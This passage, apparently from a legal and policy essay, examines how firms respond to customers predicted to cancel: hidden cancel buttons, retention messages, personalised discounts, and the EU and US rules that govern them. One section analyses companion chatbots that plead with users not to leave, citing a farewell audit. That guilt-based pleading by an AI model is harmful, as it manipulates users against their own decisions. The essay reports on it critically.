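The subscriber in the earlier example is likely to cancel because the app keeps losing her playlists. The music service could fix the fault. It could send her a message that says it expects her to leave, argues that she should stay and includes a link for cancelling. Or it could move the cancel button three menus down for her alone. The table shows how each objection applies.

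| Objection | Fixing the fault | Arguing openly | Hiding the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply if she can still cancel at once | Applies: the firm relies on a silence it helped to produce |
| Hidden influence | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply if the firm is honest about why it is writing | Applies |
| Constant adjustment | Doesn't apply | Applies if the firm keeps trying new messages until one works | Applies if the button moves with her score |
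| Bypassed reflection | Applies slightly: she may never put her complaint into words | Doesn't apply | Applies: the firm acts on her score without addressing her |
| Lost time, and symptoms treated in place of causes | Doesn't apply | Applies if the message arrives before she has thought about leaving | Applies: the playlists still disappear |
| Unequal power | Applies if only some customers get the repair | Applies if the firm can test its arguments on millions of people | Applies |
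| Adaptive preferences | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies if the firm later cites her contentment |

Fixing the underlying fault is the best response to a predicted refusal, but it matters who gets the repair. If a streaming service restores lost playlists only for customers it predicts are likely to cancel, its most loyal customers will keep losing theirs. A public complaint might have led the service to fix the fault for everyone.

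Open argument is acceptable if the firm tells the truth, says why it is writing and accepts a refusal. Firms can meet these conditions, but they can also easily break them. The most persuasive models in the experiments also made many false claims, which a subscriber has little chance of checking before she decides.

Every objection can apply to hiding the button, but some work better than others against real cancellation processes. Amazon's process was the same for everyone, so it wasn't constantly adjusted, and members could see each page. A company could defend such a process by saying that it hadn't concealed or predicted anything. The objection from consent would still apply, because each extra page led some members who had decided to leave to keep paying.

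## What the law requires when a person refuses or may refuse

Extra cancellation pages can break the law whether or not the firm predicted who would see them. Most of the relevant rules protect people who are already trying to refuse. Fewer restrict manipulation, and very few cover the prediction itself.

### Withdrawing consent and objecting in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, governs what firms do with personal data. If a firm relies on a person's consent, Article 7(3) lets her withdraw it at any time, and "it shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent." A website that lets visitors accept tracking with one click therefore can't make them write a letter to stop it. Article 7(3) covers only consent to the use of data. A subscriber who cancels is ending a contract, and consumer law governs how hard the firm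 can make that.

Article 21 covers some data that firms use without consent, such as data they claim a "legitimate interest" in using. A person can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the firm must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override her interests. If the firm uses her data for direct marketing, including related profiling, she can object without giving grounds and the firm must always stop.

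The GDPR's right to object to direct marketing comes close to a right to refuse a prediction, because it covers profiling done for that marketing. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, for instance by predicting her preferences or behaviour, and a churn score seems to fit. If a music service uses the score to decide who gets a retention email, a subscriber can make it stop. If the service uses the score to move her cancel button, it could argue that this isn't marketing, and she would have to rely on the weaker general right to object, which a company can override if it shows a compelling reason. The service would still struggle to name a compelling reason for hiding the button.

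### Interfaces, feeds and complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 25 names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance: making some choices more prominent, asking users again after they have chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

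*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers. A music service that only streams licensed albums may not be a platform. Even if it is, the directive would probably cover its cancellation pages, which would exclude them from the ban.

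Article 38 lets people refuse some predictions altogether. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, but they don't have to make it the default. The X trial suggests that this option is also limited, since a chronological feed can still show accounts that people began to follow because of the algorithm.

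In October 2025 the Commission applied the Act to a different kind of refusal, a user's report of illegal content. Platforms must give users an easy way to make these reports, but the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram added unnecessary steps and appeared to use dark patterns that could confuse people and discourage them from reporting. It also found that their appeals systems didn't seem to let users explain their case or supply evidence. Meta, which owns both, denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting tools.

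Meta's obstacles, like Amazon's cancellation pages, affected people who had already decided to act. The Commission didn't allege that Meta predicted who would complain. Its finding is also preliminary, and Meta can reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### Cancelling a subscription in the United States

Many American subscriptions are "negative options", in which a seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, an online seller can charge for one only if it discloses the terms clearly, gets the customer's informed consent and provides a "simple" way to stop the charges. The Act doesn't define "simple". A ruling in the Amazon case might have clarified the word, but the parties settled first.

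The FTC tried to be more specific in its click-to-cancel rule of October 2024, which would have required cancelling to be at least as simple as signing up. The 2023 draft would also have stopped sellers from pitching reasons to stay unless the customer agreed to hear them. The FTC dropped that part, so the final rule would still have allowed retention messages like those on Apple's confirmation page.

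The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. The court didn't decide whether easy cancellation was a good idea. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the decision revived the original 1973 rule, which covers only "prenotification" plans, where a seller announces a product, such as a book club's monthly choice, and sends it unless the customer declines.

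In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking on negative option subscriptions. It offered no draft rule and requested comments on whether a new rule was needed at all, as Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said these subscriptions can lower transaction costs and keep a service uninterrupted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026). By September the agency had not announced a replacement rule or a timetable, although it could still sue individual companies.

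States and cities have gone further. Mondaq's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) counts about 30 states with laws on automatic renewal or cancellation. New York City's rule, in force since 1 October 2026, requires businesses to let people cancel as easily as they joined and through the same channels. Businesses may not hide the cancellation instructions, hang up on callers, ignore requests or unreasonably delay them.

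The city also requires reminders before some long subscriptions renew. If a subscription has an initial paid term of at least a year and renews for at least six months, the business must send notice 15 to 45 days ahead. This limits a firm's ability to stay silent when its model predicts that a message would prompt a customer to cancel, which easy cancellation alone doesn't do.

Federal policy may make it harder to refuse automated calls and texts. People can currently withdraw consent to many of them by any reasonable means. Mondaq's *One Text To Rule Them All (Maybe)* (2026) describes a September 2026 draft from the Federal Communications Commission that would let callers specify the only valid methods, if they disclose them clearly. A customer's reply of "please leave me alone" might then not count as a refusal if the required word was "STOP".

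The proposal responds to people who deliberately reply in words that the software won't recognise and then sue, but it would also apply to people who simply wrote what they meant. The agency scheduled a vote for 30 September, and the draft could still change before then.

### The AI Act and a chatbot's plea

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only to practices that meet all three of its main elements. The Commission published guidelines in 2025 on how it interprets these elements, but only the courts' interpretations of the Act are binding.

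Suppose a user says goodbye to a companion chatbot and it replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" The table shows how each element applies to that message.

| Element | What it requires | The farewell message |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguably manipulative, because it uses guilt to stop her leaving |
| Distorted behaviour | The aim or effect of appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides differently | Uncertain |
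| Significant harm | Harm caused, or reasonably likely, to her or to others | Very unlikely from one message |

The technique isn't subliminal, since the user can read every word. It could be deceptive if she believes the program needs her, but many users know it doesn't. The company can't defend itself just by showing that nobody planned the message, because the Act covers effects as well as aims, and the guidelines recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training.

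The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In the farewell experiment, messages like this kept people in the chat slightly longer, but in most of the replies that researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving, so they seem to have known what they wanted.

The message most clearly fails the harm requirement, because losing less than half a minute of an evening is not significant harm. A stronger case would involve a dependent user who gets such pleas every night and starts to lose sleep or see less of her friends. The guidelines cover psychological harm, and the assessment takes into account how it accumulates, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the person is. A regulator would still need evidence that the pleas caused the harm, and the short farewell experiments can't provide it.

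Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This protects some of the people most at risk, but it also applies only if the harm is significant. That threshold keeps the law from banning every pushy sentence, but it leaves out a company that keeps millions of people a few minutes longer than they want.

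### California's law and the FTC's questions

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. If a reasonable person might think a chatbot was human, its operator must say that it isn't. Operators must also have a published procedure for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

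None of these duties covers what a chatbot says when an adult tries to leave. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The closest remaining duty is the break reminder, which gives minors a reason to stop, but the law doesn't expressly bar the chatbot from pleading with them when they try to leave.

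In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters and test for harm, especially to children. Of the seven, only Character Technologies makes an app that the farewell audit tested. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The answers could help show whether companies know about the kind of messages the audit examined and measure how long those messages keep people talking, which outsiders can't see.

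### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would cover many more refusals. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

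Its Article 10 would extend a ban much like the one in the Digital Services Act to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover the music service even though that service isn't a platform. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the list includes shaming people who don't choose what the business wants, and the firm gives "We're sad to see you go" as an example. That message is milder than most of the farewell messages in the audit. If regulators read the ban that broadly, it could cover expressions of polite regret as well as attempts to make people feel guilty.

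Libnanews' *Entrapped subscriptions* (2026) describes a rule that would require a reminder, stating the price and how to cancel, before a free trial becomes paid. Without the reminder or the customer's express consent to pay, the contract wouldn't bind the customer. Contracts of at least six months would also require a reminder between one month and 14 days before automatic renewal. Traders who sell through an online interface would have to provide an easily accessible way to end the contract.

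Article 17 bears more directly on companion apps. It would let adults switch off certain features that encourage use, including those that simulate personal relationships (Legal 500, *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons*, 2026). Minors shouldn't have access to such features. It is unclear how a switch would work when the simulated relationship is the whole product. One sensible reading would let users turn off pleas and unprompted messages but keep the conversation.

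Some members of the European Parliament object that an opt-out switch leaves the work to the user. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak calls relying on opting out a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until people ask for them. Many YouTube users don't know about the "Not interested" button, which gives this objection some support.

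The proposal would make it easier than under the AI Act to prove that a plea is illegal, because a listed practice counts as unfair without proof of significant harm. Consumer law concerns commercial decisions, and closing a chat isn't obviously one, but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the current directive treats a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision.

### A discount triggered by a cancellation score

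None of these rules depends on whether a firm predicted the refusal. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) comes closest to addressing prediction. It concerns prices based on what a business infers from personal data, such as how much someone would pay or whether she is likely to shop around.

The FTC says that where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business should clearly disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data used. Failing to do so is likely to be unfair or deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Telling a customer only that a price was "specially selected" for her would probably mislead her.

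Suppose a music service lists its plan at $11 a month and offers it for $8 to anyone with a churn score above 50%. The FTC's proposed policy statement on personalized pricing seems to apply, because a cancellation score is much like an estimate of whether someone will shop around. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) interprets the statement as covering individual discounts and coupons as well as prices. On that reading, the service would have to say something like, "We're offering you $8 because your listening history suggests that you may cancel." Tsoury's *The Rules Behind the Retention Offer* (2026) alerts streaming companies to the statement.

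The FTC would find it harder to prove that the discount was illegal. Deception must work to the consumer's detriment, and unfairness requires substantial injury. In all seven of the FTC's examples someone pays more, but this subscriber pays $3 less.

The subscriber who still pays $11 has the better complaint. In one of the FTC's examples, a rideshare company charges a passenger more because she has no rival's app on her phone. The music service does something similar when it charges the full price only to people who seem unlikely to leave. The statement gives no threshold for when a full price becomes a surcharge, but $11 is fairly clearly the ordinary price if one customer in twenty gets the discount. If most customers get it, $11 looks more like a surcharge for loyalty, and calling $8 a special offer could mislead people.

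A firm also can't rely on the statement as settled law. The FTC commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on it, and the comment period closed on 25 September 2026 (Tonsager, Ponder and Kim, *Mapping The Shifting Landscape Of Algorithmic Pricing Laws*, 2026). *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance, 2026), dated 2 December, still calls the statement a draft, but the article's wording suggests that the lawyers wrote it before comments closed. Even a final version wouldn't bind anyone, because the FTC would have to prove in each case that a firm broke an existing law.

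States may act first. Mondaq's *All Eyes On Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports that New Jersey has passed the first state personalised-pricing law that lets individuals sue, and that bills are pending in about two dozen states.

EU consumer law already requires online sellers to tell customers, before they agree to a contract, if automated decision-making has personalised the price. Unlike the FTC's draft, it doesn't require sellers to say what the personalisation is based on. The Digital Fairness Act would ban harmful personalised pricing only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out, so the ban is narrower than the headlines suggest, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

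### Whether anyone has to tell her

None of the rules above expressly requires a firm to tell a subscriber, without her asking, that it expects her to cancel. The FTC's draft statement would come closest, but only when the prediction affects a price. It would require no disclosure if the firm used the same prediction to choose a guilt-inducing message, because it doesn't cover targeted advertising.

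In the EU, a customer could probably get her churn score by asking for it. The GDPR requires firms to give people a copy of their personal data on request, and a score linked to a named customer is probably personal data. But few people would think to request a score they have never heard of. Firms must also explain the purposes for which they use personal data, though a firm may mention only "improving customer retention" in its privacy notice. Firms have stronger duties to explain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but a discount or a moved button would seldom qualify.

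She has a right to object to marketing based on her score, but she may never learn that there is anything to object to. A law could close this gap by requiring firms to tell people when they act on a predicted refusal.

### The case against a new duty

Such notices would often be wrong, because many of the people a churn test flags would have stayed anyway. A notice might also prompt some of them to leave, as the South American operator's calls did. That is bad for the firm, but not necessarily for a customer who has been paying for something she doesn't use.

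Business groups worry more about losing discounts. Palomarez, in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg*, argues that the FTC's draft would cover ordinary offers meant to win customers back. He says small firms without lawyers might stop making such offers, while large competitors could absorb the cost. He adds that most people click through privacy notices without studying them, so more notices could make them less attentive to all of them. In *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026), Truth in Advertising reports that it and other consumer advocates told the FTC that disclosure wasn't enough.

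A duty to notify people would also be hard to define. A pop-up about each request that Chrome silences would defeat the purpose of silencing it, though Chrome's small crossed-out bell gives notice without interrupting anyone. A recommender trained to maximise listening time may never compute a churn score, so firms could use such systems to avoid a law that covered only explicit scores.

These objections are strongest against requiring a notice for every prediction. They are weaker against requiring firms to tell people why they got a particular price, which takes one sentence in an offer the firm is already sending. When a firm puts the cancel button three menus down for customers who seem likely to press it, a better remedy than a notice would be a law against making refusal harder for people the firm expects to refuse. Regulators would need access to firms' records to enforce it, because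 a customer can't tell whether the button is easier for others to find.
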